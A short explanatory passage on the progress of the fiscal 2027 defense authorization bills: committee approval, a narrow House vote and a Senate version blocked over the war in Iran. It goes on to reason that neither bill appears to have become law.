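The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The full House passed it 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason.

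Whether either bill has since become law is uncertain, but some indirect evidence suggests that neither has. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists committee and floor action but no compromise text or public law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of a spending bill, cites the act by its Senate bill number. If the bills are still pending, negotiators could change or drop any of the test provisions. Section numbers differ between versions of the bills, so it is safer to look up a provision by subject.
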